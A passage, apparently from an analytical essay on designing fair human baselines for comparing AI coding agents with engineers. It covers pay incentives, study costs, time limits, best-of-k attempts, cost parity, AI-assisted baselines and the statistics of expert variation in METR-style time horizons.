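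The contributor was more worried about the tasks whose length METR estimated. Nobody completed the contributor's own task under baseline conditions, so the main evidence for its length was the hours a playtester reported. The contributor had to recruit and manage that playtester, and trusted them, but distrusted an arrangement in which both of them earned more if the reported hours were higher. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

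However, the contributor reran METR's analysis with only the measured tasks and found that the trend barely moved. One possible reason is that most of the estimated tasks were too hard for any model of the time, so errors in their length had little effect on the fitted curves. Those errors will matter more as models begin to solve these tasks. In METR's newer task suite, Tadepalli counts 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, only five of which have a measured human time.

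Two of the paper's authors replied, and neither disputed the point about pay. Much of the exchange concerned a separate calculation about tasks that might have leaked into training data, which the contributor corrected after the replies. One author said that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining, plus more on task bounties and infrastructure, and had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. That author also wished every task had a baseline. The other said that METR was most confident that its tasks showed some exponential trend, less confident in the exact doubling time, and least confident in the exact horizons. The lower confidence in exact horizons matters to anyone certifying a superhuman coder, because a certificate depends on the exact level of human performance, while a trend can hold despite a constant error in that level.

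### How a poker match paid its professionals

Elite opponents can also be paid by performance. In January 2017 Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each professional played 30,000 hands over 20 days, for a total of 120,000. The organisers divided $200,000 among the four according to how well each did against Libratus, an average of $50,000 per player, or $2,500 a day. Libratus finished about $1.77 million ahead in chips, but the professionals did not have to pay those losses in real money.

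A coding study could copy two features of this scheme. First, players who were losing could still earn more by losing less, so they had a reason to concentrate until the last day. A flat fee, or a prize only for beating the machine, would have removed that reason once the match looked lost. Second, players couldn't earn more by switching to an easier opponent. The problem with METR's scheme was that it allowed this kind of switch.

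Coding is harder to pay for in this way. Over 30,000 hands of poker, much of the luck evens out, so a player's result reflects skill and effort reasonably well. But an engineer who attempts only four tasks may earn the largest share because two of them involved a familiar library. Testers could reduce this problem by giving every engineer the same tasks, tying perhaps a quarter of the pay to results, and guaranteeing the rest.

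### What a study would cost

Suppose a study has 20 tasks, and five engineers each spend eight hours on every task, at an illustrative $200 an hour. That is 100 attempts and 800 hours, which cost $160,000. If each attempt takes 40 hours instead, the study needs 4,000 hours and costs $800,000. The table shows the cost at other rates.

| Basis for the rate | Hourly rate | Eight-hour tasks | Forty-hour tasks |
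|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $200 | $160,000 | $800,000 |
| TasteVal's average | $119 | $95,200 | $476,000 |
| METR's advert, if three of five succeed | $150 | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| An engineer on $1 million a year | $500 | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |

TasteVal's rate is the best evidence of what people with experience at leading AI organisations will accept, and it is well below $200. But its experts were researchers, and some may already have left those organisations. The rate in the $500 row is closer to a current senior engineer's pay.

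METR (2026) also used $150 an hour in a July note about the public NanoGPT speed competition. After interviewing two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% of speed takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400. It warned that the value of these people's time was especially uncertain. That uncertainty affects claims based on cost, because the note compares agents with people by how much improvement each achieves for the same money. At $500 an hour, the same 1% would cost $8,000, and the same agent would look more than three times as competitive.

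Testers must budget for failed attempts and preparation as well as successful attempts. If they need five successes on each of 20 tasks and people succeed 61% of the time, as on HCAST, they must pay for about 164 attempts. At eight hours per attempt and $200 an hour, that comes to $262,000, or less if the failures end early. On forty-hour tasks, a 50% success rate would double the bill from $800,000 to $1.6 million. Ten paid hours of reading per attempt, about the middle of TasteVal's range, would cost $200,000 for 100 attempts. The attempts themselves would cost $160,000 at eight hours each.

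Computing costs vary widely. The 40 hours of chip time in a TasteVal attempt cost only $100. In METR's NanoGPT runs, where agents had continuous use of four multi-chip machines, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. Creating the tasks also costs money, and Rein told Filan that it was the most expensive and difficult part of METR's work at the time.

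TasteVal reports an average full cost of $9,123 per expert attempt, which can be used to check these sums. At that rate, its 24 attempts cost about $219,000, and 100 would cost about $912,000. The experts had a computing limit of 40 hours, but the median expert worked for 67 hours, so a budget based on the limit would have been far too small.

For tasks that take weeks, finding programmers with enough time may be harder than paying them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that a single 160-hour attempt costs $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. One hundred attempts would cost $800,000 at that rate and $3.2 million at $200 an hour. An AI company could easily pay either sum, but Lee expects that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to find the time. Long tasks may therefore need a substitute for timing people directly.

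### Records that reveal weak effort

When an engineer stops early, the most useful thing to record is what they did next. Someone who leaves after an hour and starts another paid task the same afternoon probably left to earn more. Testers can also ask everyone who stops to estimate how many more hours the task needed and how likely they were to succeed if they had continued. If people regularly leave with a 30% chance of success, the measured success rate is too low, and their estimates show roughly by how much. METR's problem would shrink if testers booked each person for one task a day, because anyone who left early would lose the rest of the day's wages.

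Unused time is easy to measure but harder to interpret, since an engineer may stop because the work is finished. On RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues based the human standard on people who spent between seven and nine hours on a task, which excludes anyone who left early. Those who stayed may have done so because the task was going well.

TasteVal prevented early exits by requiring everyone to use the whole computing budget. Judging by the logs, the experts probably didn't waste it on pointless experiments, though a bored expert could have. The experts whose attempts set the standard proposed about 49 experiments per run, compared with 24 for Opus 5.5. All 24 experts also questioned the assistant that reported on the coding agent's progress, typically 28 times, while only 69% of the AI models' runs included any such question. Jaffe and Sherburn also report that GPT-5 was still improving its result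 after 30 of the 40 hours in 21% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 43%. The same figure for people would help to show how many of them kept working to the end rather than just staying.

The most direct way to test for full effort is to vary the bonus. Testers could randomly assign a large success bonus to 50 of the 100 attempts in the budget above and a small one to the other 50. If 60% succeed with the large bonus and 40% with the small one, people in the low-bonus group were not giving full effort, and their results should not set the human standard. That gap of 20 percentage points is about the smallest that a study of this size could distinguish from luck. If the two groups do equally well, either everyone was already trying hard or the larger bonus was still too small to matter to people who earn $500 an hour.

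## Giving people and agents comparable conditions

Engineers who give their full effort can beat an agent under one set of rules and lose to it under another. Even when both sides follow the same rules, a rule can suit one side much better. For instance, an agent can make sixteen attempts overnight, while a person may need the first hour to find their way around an unfamiliar project. Testers therefore have to choose each condition deliberately and publish which side it probably helps.

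| Condition | Choice that tends to help the agent | Choice that tends to help people |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | An hour or two | A full day or more |
| Attempts | Many, keeping the best | One |
| Scorer | Unlimited use | Little or no use before the end |
| Computing | A budget as large as an engineer's wages | A small fixed budget |
| Internet | None | Full access |
| Context | A project new to everyone | A project the engineers maintain |
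| AI assistance for people | Forbidden | Allowed |

### How the time limit changed the winner

On RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, who won depended on the time limit. The test consists of seven environments, each an open-ended, automatically scored research-engineering problem. One task is to make a script that fine-tunes a language model run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour. Another is to restore as much performance as possible to a model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, have been scrambled. A third is to use only small training runs to find the best design for a run at least 50 times larger. For the human data, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

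With two hours per environment, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts narrowly led. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast page about the test, people need time to orient themselves and get little done in the first two hours, but they are much better than the agents at making progress hour after hour. The median human scores cited earlier, 0.12 at two hours and 0.66 at eight, fit this account. An agent that scored four times the human median at two hours would have 0.48, still well below the human median at eight hours.

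A two-hour limit mainly tests how quickly someone can get started, which is reasonable for a claim about small, urgent fixes. But an engineer at an AI company often has days for a hard problem, so even eight hours is a short test of that person's ability.

The same number of working hours also takes people and agents different amounts of calendar time. Forty working hours take a person a week, but an agent can complete them in less than two days. If the claim is about speed, testers should report both working hours and calendar time.

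### Keeping the best of several attempts

Each expert attempt on RE-Bench lasted eight hours, so the human score for 32 hours is the best of four attempts. An agent's 32 hours can be split into shorter runs, such as sixteen of two hours each.

If one attempt reaches a given standard with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that the best of *k* attempts reaches it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

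The invented figures below show how extra attempts can change who is ahead.

| | Agent, in two-hour runs | People, in eight-hour attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Good result from one attempt | 40% | 60% |
| Excellent result from one attempt | 1% | 15% |
| Good result within 8 hours | 87% (4 runs) | 60% (1 attempt) |
| Excellent result within 8 hours | 4% | 15% |
| Good result within 32 hours | Over 99% (16 runs) | 97% (4 attempts) |
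| Excellent result within 32 hours | 15% | 48% |

After eight hours, the agent is more likely to have a good result and the person an excellent one, so the comparison is close. After 32 hours, both almost certainly have a good result, so the difference comes from excellent results, which the person is three times as likely to have. RE-Bench's ranking could have reversed in this way if the experts' attempts occasionally went extremely well and the agents' hardly ever did.

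Best-of-k also differs between agents and humans. Sixteen agent runs all come from the same system, while four human attempts usually come from four people, who each have to learn the problem from scratch. RE-Bench therefore can't show what one expert would have achieved in 32 hours of continuous work.

Picking an agent's best attempt is easy when a program scores them all, but on ordinary work someone has to read each one. Kwa and colleagues report that when METR tested contractors and agents on issues from one of its own repositories, the maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each submission. At that rate, choosing the best of sixteen would have taken nearly an hour, and the maintainers could fix some of those issues themselves in five minutes. For a claim about work without an automatic score, the agent should have to choose which attempt to submit, and its total time and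 spending should include every attempt it made.

### What agents achieve now

The agents in those RE-Bench results are now two years old, and newer ones do far better on similar problems. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) tested agents on 100 open-ended scientific research problems, giving each agent a working solution and up to 12 hours to improve it. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, and both passed the expert solution within two hours on average.

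In 2024, people overtook the agents somewhere between two and eight hours. They could not do so on REE, because the expert solution was fixed and nobody spent the same 12 hours improving it. The REE result shows that agents can quickly beat existing methods on most of these problems. Xuan found that they did this mainly by adapting or combining established techniques. A strong engineer starting from the same solution might have beaten many of those methods too. TasteVal is better evidence of how agents compare with people, because it gave both the same computing budget, and Opus 5.5 led there as well.

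Other recent scores look much lower because they are measured against a different target. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers, covering work such as choosing training data and designing models. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score. That best score can be 100% accuracy or zero error, which may be impossible for any engineer to reach, so the 29.7% does not show whether people would do better.

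In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the published gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents failed to match a real human achievement, but it was only one technique, and it came from researchers who had succeeded and published. Another group given the same assignment might also have fallen well short.

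In September, METR (2026) judged a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic, which makes the model, had an opportunity to edit METR's summary. Testers can no longer assume that giving people eight hours will put them ahead on automatically scored tasks. Testers would need to time strong engineers against current agents to find out whether a longer limit still puts people ahead.

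### Access to the scorer and the internet

On RE-Bench, agents ran the scoring program about 25 to 37 times an hour, and people ran it 3.4 times. Over eight hours, that is about 200 to 296 scores for an agent and about 27 for a person. An agent can make a small change, check the score, keep the change if it helped, and repeat this hundreds of times.

For some jobs, making better use of an automatic score is a fair advantage. An engineer who wants a program to run faster can time it as often as they like, and an agent that makes better use of the timer is better at the job. But much coding has no such score. For example, an engineer can't run a program to find out whether a new payment page is what the shop wanted.

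Frequent scoring also makes it more likely that the best score is partly luck. Suppose repeated timings of the same program vary with a standard deviation of 2%. If an agent tries 250 versions that are all equally fast, the best will look about 5.6% faster than it is. With 27 versions, it will look about 4% faster. Testers can remove most of this error by scoring the final submission again on new data, and RSI Bench does something similar by scoring each submission on a hidden test.

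Agents can be poor judges of their own work. *AppSci-Bench* keeps the official tests hidden until the end, so the builder has to write its own. Of 132 agent builds, 65% reached a near-perfect score on their own tests. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers examined, the model's scores for its own work rose by an average of 16.9 points, while the hidden scores rose by only 3.2. Tasks with a visible scorer would not reveal this weakness, so the score should be hidden from both the agents and the engineers in some of the certification tasks.

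Disconnecting both sides from the internet prevents them from copying published solutions, but it puts people at a greater disadvantage because they lose access to manuals, while agents keep much of what they learned from those manuals in training. In the recordings cited earlier, METR's baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. Contractors on METR's own repository had to find out about DVC, a tool the project used to manage data. Kwa and colleagues found that AI models consistently had knowledge of such tools already.

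Testers could give people an offline copy of the documentation and use problems with no published solution. Full internet access would be closer to ordinary work, but testers would need to check both sides' logs for copied answers. Even if they found none, a model could have seen the solution during training.

### Equal spending

In these tests, both agents and people use computing to run experiments. Agents also use it to think, whereas a person's thinking is paid for in wages. TasteVal's 40-hour limit covered the experiments but not the computing that the models used to think.

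One way to compare an agent with an engineer is a cost-parity rule, under which the agent may spend no more on computing than the engineer earns for the same task. An engineer who works for eight hours at $150 an hour earns $1,200. If one agent run costs $40, the agent may make 30 runs and keep the best. The rule gives testers a reason for choosing a particular *k*, the number of runs allowed.

The result still depends on which human the agent is compared with. In the shop example, the agent broke the rule because its computing cost $900 and the contractor cost only $600. A top engineer paid $500 an hour would earn $1,000 for two hours, which would put the same agent within budget. The agent fails on cost against the contractor, although it is faster, and on speed against the top engineer.

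Giving an agent and an engineer equal budgets leaves other conditions unequal. The agent can spend its $1,200 on 30 simultaneous runs and finish in an hour, while the engineer can't be copied to work in parallel. AI companies also set their models' prices, so they could give an agent more attempts by cutting prices, without improving its ability. Counting only the engineer's wages leaves out the employer's other costs and the cost of any experiments the engineer runs.

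The time other people spend checking the work also matters. Kwa and colleagues say that an agent is competitive on real work only if its total cost is below the cost of a maintainer doing the job, and they plan to include the effort of scoring the agent's work in that total. At $150 an hour, a maintainer's five-minute fix costs $12.50, and judging one submission for 3.5 minutes costs $8.75. An agent that needs two attempts would cost $17.50 in checking alone, which is more than the maintainer's fix. The same agent could still be much cheaper than a contractor who takes 81 minutes at $100 an hour, which comes to $135.

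In METR's NanoGPT comparison, six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 on making the training run faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR's estimate, which is uncertain, is that spending $10,000 on wages for human contributors would produce a gain of about 4%. Every model started from an entry that people had already optimised heavily, so the easy improvements were gone. An agent might look much better value on an unoptimised program, so a cost comparison applies only to the starting point the testers chose.

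Like a single time limit, a single budget can hide a change in the ranking. METR's *Notes* list Tom Cunningham's July 2026 survey of measures that compare agents with people as spending changes. A graph of score against spending would show where the agent stops improving and whether the engineer is ahead at that point.

### Newcomers and maintainers

What a person already knows about a project can matter more than any of the limits. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, though this finding comes from only four issues.

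| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Extra time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 16 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min, still needing changes | 93 min | 5.7 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min, on a slight variant | 64 min | 14 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 19 |

The ratios vary widely, but the extra time is similar in every row, at about 80 minutes on average. A newcomer may need an hour or so to understand the project before starting useful work. If the extra time is the same for jobs of any length, it would add only 3% to a forty-hour job. If newcomers were ten times slower throughout, the job would take them 400 hours. Larger jobs probably need more knowledge of the project, so the answer may lie between these extremes. The one long issue in METR's set took a maintainer 235 minutes, but there is no contractor's time to compare it with.

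Context is also only part of the explanation. Some contractors had forgotten what bootstrapping was. The project used it, but it is a standard statistical method that engineers can learn anywhere. Engineers with better general knowledge might have needed much less than 80 extra minutes.

METR tried GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on these issues. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. They failed in all of about 30 runs on issue 11, which required simple comments in ten files. These are old models, but the comparison shows why a time horizon based on newcomers can exaggerate what an agent would do for a project's maintainers, since a job counted as an hour and a half might take a maintainer five minutes.

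A newcomer is the right comparison when a newcomer would do the work in practice, such as a new program, a one-off job for a freelancer, or a task whose instructions contain everything that matters. Claims that agents could replace a company's staff or speed up work on its existing code require a comparison with maintainers. So does the superhuman coder definition, because an AI company's engineers mostly work on systems they know.

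*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) used a standard of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The tasks didn't test coding alone, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would compare with an engineer. But the two models in the title rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so a model can lead such an index and still fall short of what insiders expect.

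When an agent is compared with a project's maintainers, it should receive the documentation, change history and discussions that they could consult. Otherwise the test partly measures access to information. Testers could also pay strong outside engineers to learn the codebase before the test. Two weeks of preparation at $200 an hour would cost $16,000 per engineer, and the engineers' results would show how much of the maintainers' advantage a capable newcomer can make up in that time.

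### Whether engineers may use AI

Measuring human skill alone requires forbidding AI tools, but good engineers increasingly refuse to work without them. In a study that began in August 2025, METR asked 57 open-source developers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

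More developers also declined to take part, although METR's lower pay probably contributed. AI appeared to save developers from METR's earlier study 18% of their time and new recruits 4%, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the missing developers and tasks were those AI was likely to help most.

A ban on AI would distort a human baseline in a similar way. The engineers who rely most on AI would stay away, and those who came might be out of practice at working without it. Suppose the top engineer in the shop example could once add the payment method in two hours without AI, but now needs three and a half. The agent's three hours would then look superhuman, even though the agent had not improved.

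RE-Bench let its experts use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues note may have raised the human scores. It therefore compared agents with people who could use the AI assistants of 2024, one of three comparisons that a claim of superhuman ability might involve.

| Comparison | What it means if the agent does better |
|---|---|
| Agent against an unaided person | The agent exceeds human skill on these tasks |
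| Agent against a person using their normal AI tools | The agent improves on how engineers already work |
| Person using an agent against the same agent alone | The person no longer improves the result |

An agent can win one of these comparisons and lose another. For example, an unaided engineer might need two hours for a task, the same engineer with last year's assistant one hour, and a new agent alone an hour and a half. The agent would beat the unaided engineer but lose to the engineer working normally, with the assistant. If the engineer and the new agent together need 40 minutes, the engineer is still worth employing.

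The automated coder milestone applies the first comparison to a whole company. It compares AI working without engineers to engineers working without AI. A company could reach the milestone while its engineers were still making the AI much more productive.

*AppSci-Bench* comes closest to the third comparison. Two people attempted each of its seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours and help from Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The researchers compared them with Opus 4.8 working alone for up to three hours. The people had the higher average score on four tasks and the agent on three. Across all seven, the people averaged 0.58 and the agent 0.54.

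Almost all of that gap comes from one task, checking suppliers' invoices, on which both people scored 0.99 and the agent averaged 0.72. On the other six tasks, the people's average and the agent's are practically equal. The people's one clear strength was finding out what the customer wanted. They obtained 83% of the relevant requirements by asking questions, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8.

This is weak evidence about what people add, because the conditions differed. The agent's scores came only from builds that succeeded, which helped the agent. But it worked in the researchers' own software instead of Claude Code, which may have held it back. On a stricter measure, a later model, Opus 5, scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in the researchers' software. To isolate the person's contribution, testers would have to give the agent the same software, time and number of attempts as the person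 using it.

A fourth design gives every participant an AI assistant instead of banning AI. In the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like one of the RE-Bench environments. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

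The limit counted only active human time. This addresses a problem in METR's earlier study, where some developers found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, so AI enthusiasts had less reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot used only one task, and it compared two assistants. Fable 5 could be 1.8 times as helpful as Opus 4.6 without being able to beat an engineer by itself.

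The online proposal *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a way to connect such results to unaided work. Engineers would use the latest AI on tasks that have an estimated completion time without it, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. Fifty tasks averaging an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per new model. By contrast, timing a single unaided 80-hour attempt would cost $16,000 at $200 an hour. However, the study would rely on estimates of the unaided times. If a top engineer would have taken only 20 hours to write the interpreter, the study would overstate the speed-up fourfold.

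## Measuring how much experts differ

Two engineers with the same pay, tools and time limit can differ by hours in how long they take to finish the same task. Part of the gap is between-person spread, meaning lasting differences in skill. The rest is run-to-run spread, which comes from luck and circumstance. A claim about elite engineers concerns lasting skill, but a single recorded time also reflects luck and circumstance.

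Suppose an engineer needs one hour for a task that takes most people four. The engineer may be consistently four times as fast, or may have fixed a similar bug the week before. Repeating the task won't show which is true, because the engineer now knows the solution. Testers have to time the same person on other tasks of the same kind.

### From 28 to 1 to about 2 to 1

The most famous figure for differences among programmers, 28 to 1, comes from a 1966 experiment in which twelve experienced professionals debugged a maze-solving program. The slowest took 170 hours and the fastest took 6. Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. Eugene Grant described the experiment again in a 1968 article, which was easier to find than the original but left out the raw data.

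Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reanalyzed that data. Half of the programmers debugged at an interactive terminal, while the other half waited two hours for the result of each run, and the 28:1 ratio compared people across both groups. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three people also used low-level assembly language instead of the recommended high-level language. Two of them were the slowest of all, and without the three the ratio was 9.5 to 1.

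Prechelt then collected times for 614 people on 61 tasks. The typical person in the slower half of a group took about twice as long as the typical person in the faster half. The ratio between the slowest and fastest quarters was usually two or three. The gaps were larger for writing programs than for maintaining them, and were not larger for longer tasks. Most of these people were students, who probably differ less than working programmers do. But Prechelt cites a field study of 166 professionals from 35 organisations that found almost the same ratio between the halves, 1.9. Few of the experiments made everyone continue until the program was correct, so some of the fast times came from people who handed in worse work.

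*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) illustrates how much the choice of ratio matters. In another of Prechelt's datasets, people who wrote the same program in Java took between 3.8 and 63 hours, a 17-fold difference. The 75th-percentile time was only 2.55 times the 25th-percentile time.

None of these ratios separates skill from luck. *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020) criticizes the classic studies for this and describes an attempt to improve on them using data from training courses in the Personal Software Process, a method for managing one's own programming work. Each student in these courses writes several programs. According to Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball*, the study came from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and traced much of the variation to a few very poor performers and to large day-to-day changes in each person's productivity.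 Apart from these two factors, the gap between top and normal performers was not that large. This is good evidence that luck and circumstance matter, but training exercises may be too easy to show what the best engineers can do on a hard problem.

METR's recent data show a wider spread than Prechelt's. In March 2026, METR estimated how far individual successful attempts fall from a task's true length, and one standard deviation was a factor of about 2.2. If log times follow a bell curve, the slower half would take about 2.9 times as long as the faster half, compared with 2 times in Prechelt's data. METR's participants had different specialities and sometimes got tasks that suited them badly, which could explain the difference. METR's figure also combines skill and luck.

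### The spread in RE-Bench scores

RE-Bench measures the quality of work after a fixed time instead of the time taken to finish. After eight hours, human scores vary widely around a median of 0.66. Lifland and colleagues put the 90th percentile at about 1.22, well below the 1.5 they guess the best human would average. These scores can't be converted directly into speeds because they don't rise in proportion to time. Quadrupling the time from two hours to eight multiplied the median score by five and a half.

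These figures do allow a rough check on the guess of 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the distance from the median to the 90th percentile implies a standard deviation of about 0.44, which puts 1.5 about 1.9 standard deviations above the median. If all of the variation came from lasting differences in skill, about one person in 37 would average 1.5 or more. If skill accounted for only half of the variance, about one in 300 would. RE-Bench had 61 experts, so it may well have included someone at that level in the first case but probably not in the second. Some of the variation also comes from the tasks, because high scores are easier to reach on some of the seven than on others, and this leaves even less to be explained by skill.

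RE-Bench can't show which case is right. Its 61 experts made 71 attempts, so at least 51 of them tried only once, and we can't tell how much their scores would have changed on another task. The world's best engineers may also be much stronger than anyone in this pool, so 1.5 remains a guess.

### How far ahead the fastest person will be

As with applicants on a qualification task, the fastest person in a group has usually been lucky, and it is easy to calculate how much luck inflates their lead. The calculation here assumes that work times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, which gives the long tail of slow times that Prechelt found. It sets one standard deviation to a factor of 2.3, the figure that *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used for METR's baseliners, so a person one standard deviation faster than the median is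 2.3 times as fast.

The typical lead of the fastest of *n* people over the median person is:

lead = 2.3^*m*

Here *m* is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the median. It is 1.54 for ten people and 2.51 for a hundred. The fastest of ten is therefore about 3.6 times as fast as the median person, and the fastest of a hundred is about 8 times as fast.

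If half of the variance comes from luck, only half of the winner's lead, measured in logarithms, will carry over to another task. The expected lead on the next task is therefore the square root of the lead on the first.

| People, each timed once | Lead of the fastest | Same person's expected lead on the next task | Lead of the most skilled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
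| 30 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

On a task that takes the median engineer eight hours, the fastest of a hundred engineers finishes in about one hour. The same person will probably need nearly three hours for the next task of that length. The most skilled of the hundred would typically need less than two hours, but someone else is often fastest on a single attempt. Testers who report that the best of a hundred engineers works eight times as fast as the median would therefore be claiming nearly twice the most skilled engineer's actual lead.

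By the same arithmetic, the ratio of slowest to fastest grows with the size of the group, which is Prechelt's main objection to the 28-to-1 figure. With a spread of 2.3, the ratio is typically about 13 to 1 for ten people and 65 to 1 for a hundred, even though skill varies no more in the larger group.

These leads depend heavily on the assumed spread. Prechelt's typical ratios imply a factor closer to 1.6, which would make the fastest of ten only about twice as fast as the median and the fastest of a hundred about three times as fast. The bell curve may also fit poorly at the extremes. Nobody can finish in less time than it takes to read the instructions and run the tests, while someone who knows a much better method may be faster than the curve predicts. Prechelt saw hints of two distinct groups in some experiments, where the times seemed to have two peaks.

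### More people or more tasks

Averaging each person's results over several tasks removes some of the luck. The reliability of such an average is the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences between people:

reliability = person variance / (person variance + run variance / *k*)

Here *k* is the number of tasks per person. If luck and skill contribute equally, the reliability is 0.5 for one task, 0.8 for four and 0.9 for nine. If luck contributes more, testers need many more tasks.

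| Tasks per person | Luck is a quarter of the variance | Luck is half | Luck is three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

To find out which column applies, testers can give the same people several tasks each, subtract each task's average log time from their log times, and measure how much each person's results still vary. Some of this variation may arise because a task suits one person's speciality, which the formula counts as luck. A panel that attempts only database tasks will therefore produce more reliable averages than one that attempts a mixture, but those averages will support a claim only about database work.

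With a fixed budget, testers must choose between more people and more tasks. In the earlier example, 100 eight-hour attempts at $200 an hour cost $160,000. The table below shows some ways to divide those attempts, again assuming a total spread of 2.3 and that half of the variance is due to luck.

| People | Tasks each | Reliability | True lead of the person who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
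| 50 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.95 | 2.0 |

Testing 25 people on four tasks each finds as strong a winner as testing 100 people on one task each, and it measures that winner's speed much more precisely. One standard deviation of luck in a person's average falls from a factor of 1.8 with one task to 1.34 with four. Testing five people on 20 tasks each would give very precise results, but those people probably wouldn't be elite.

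Even with four tasks, luck accounts for about a fifth of the winner's measured lead on a log scale. Testers can avoid this by using those tasks only to choose the strongest engineers, then timing those engineers on new tasks. The new times are fair because they played no part in the choice. However, this leaves fewer attempts for the search.

A claim about typical professionals needs more people with fewer attempts each, since the testers no longer have to identify particular individuals. Leaving aside differences between tasks, a hundred people with one attempt each would give the median time to within about 9% (one standard deviation). Ten people with ten attempts each would give it only to within about 22%, because an unusually strong or weak group of ten remains unusual however many tasks it attempts.

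Agents are easier than people to test repeatedly, because they can start the same task again without remembering the last run. But extra runs of one task give testers less information than they might expect. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when METR ran the same AI on the same task repeatedly, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if each run were an independent draw at the success rate predicted from the task's length. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so testers need a wide range of tasks for agents as well as for people.

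### What the spread does to time horizons

METR's time horizons depend on a small number of human attempts, typically about four per task according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. METR then treats every task length as exact in its analysis.

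In November 2026 ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with the uncertainty in task lengths included. The confidence intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The small effect makes sense if errors on different tasks are independent, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel over 228 tasks.

An error shared by all the tasks does not cancel. If METR had used people who were all 2.3 times as fast, every task length would be divided by 2.3. In METR's formula, the chance of success depends only on the ratio between the horizon and the task length, so every horizon would also be divided by 2.3. ErnestScribbler reports that a systematic error the size of the between-person spread would shift horizons by this factor in either direction. METR's March 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, would become 5.2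 hours with the faster people and 27.6 hours with people slower by the same factor. The doubling time would stay the same, since every model's horizon would change by the same factor.

The factor of 2.3 may overstate how much faster a more skilled panel would be. If it comes from comparing single attempts by different people, it includes luck, which would not make a whole panel faster. If luck accounts for half of the variance, a panel one standard deviation higher in lasting skill would be 1.8 times as fast. However, a panel of elite engineers could be well over one standard deviation above METR's pool, so the difference in speed could also be larger than 2.3 times.

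Independent errors can still bias the horizons of the strongest models. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to include some whose recorded times are too long by chance, just as the fastest engineer on one task was probably lucky. METR tried to measure this bias by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This suggests that removing the error would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

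### How to count failed attempts

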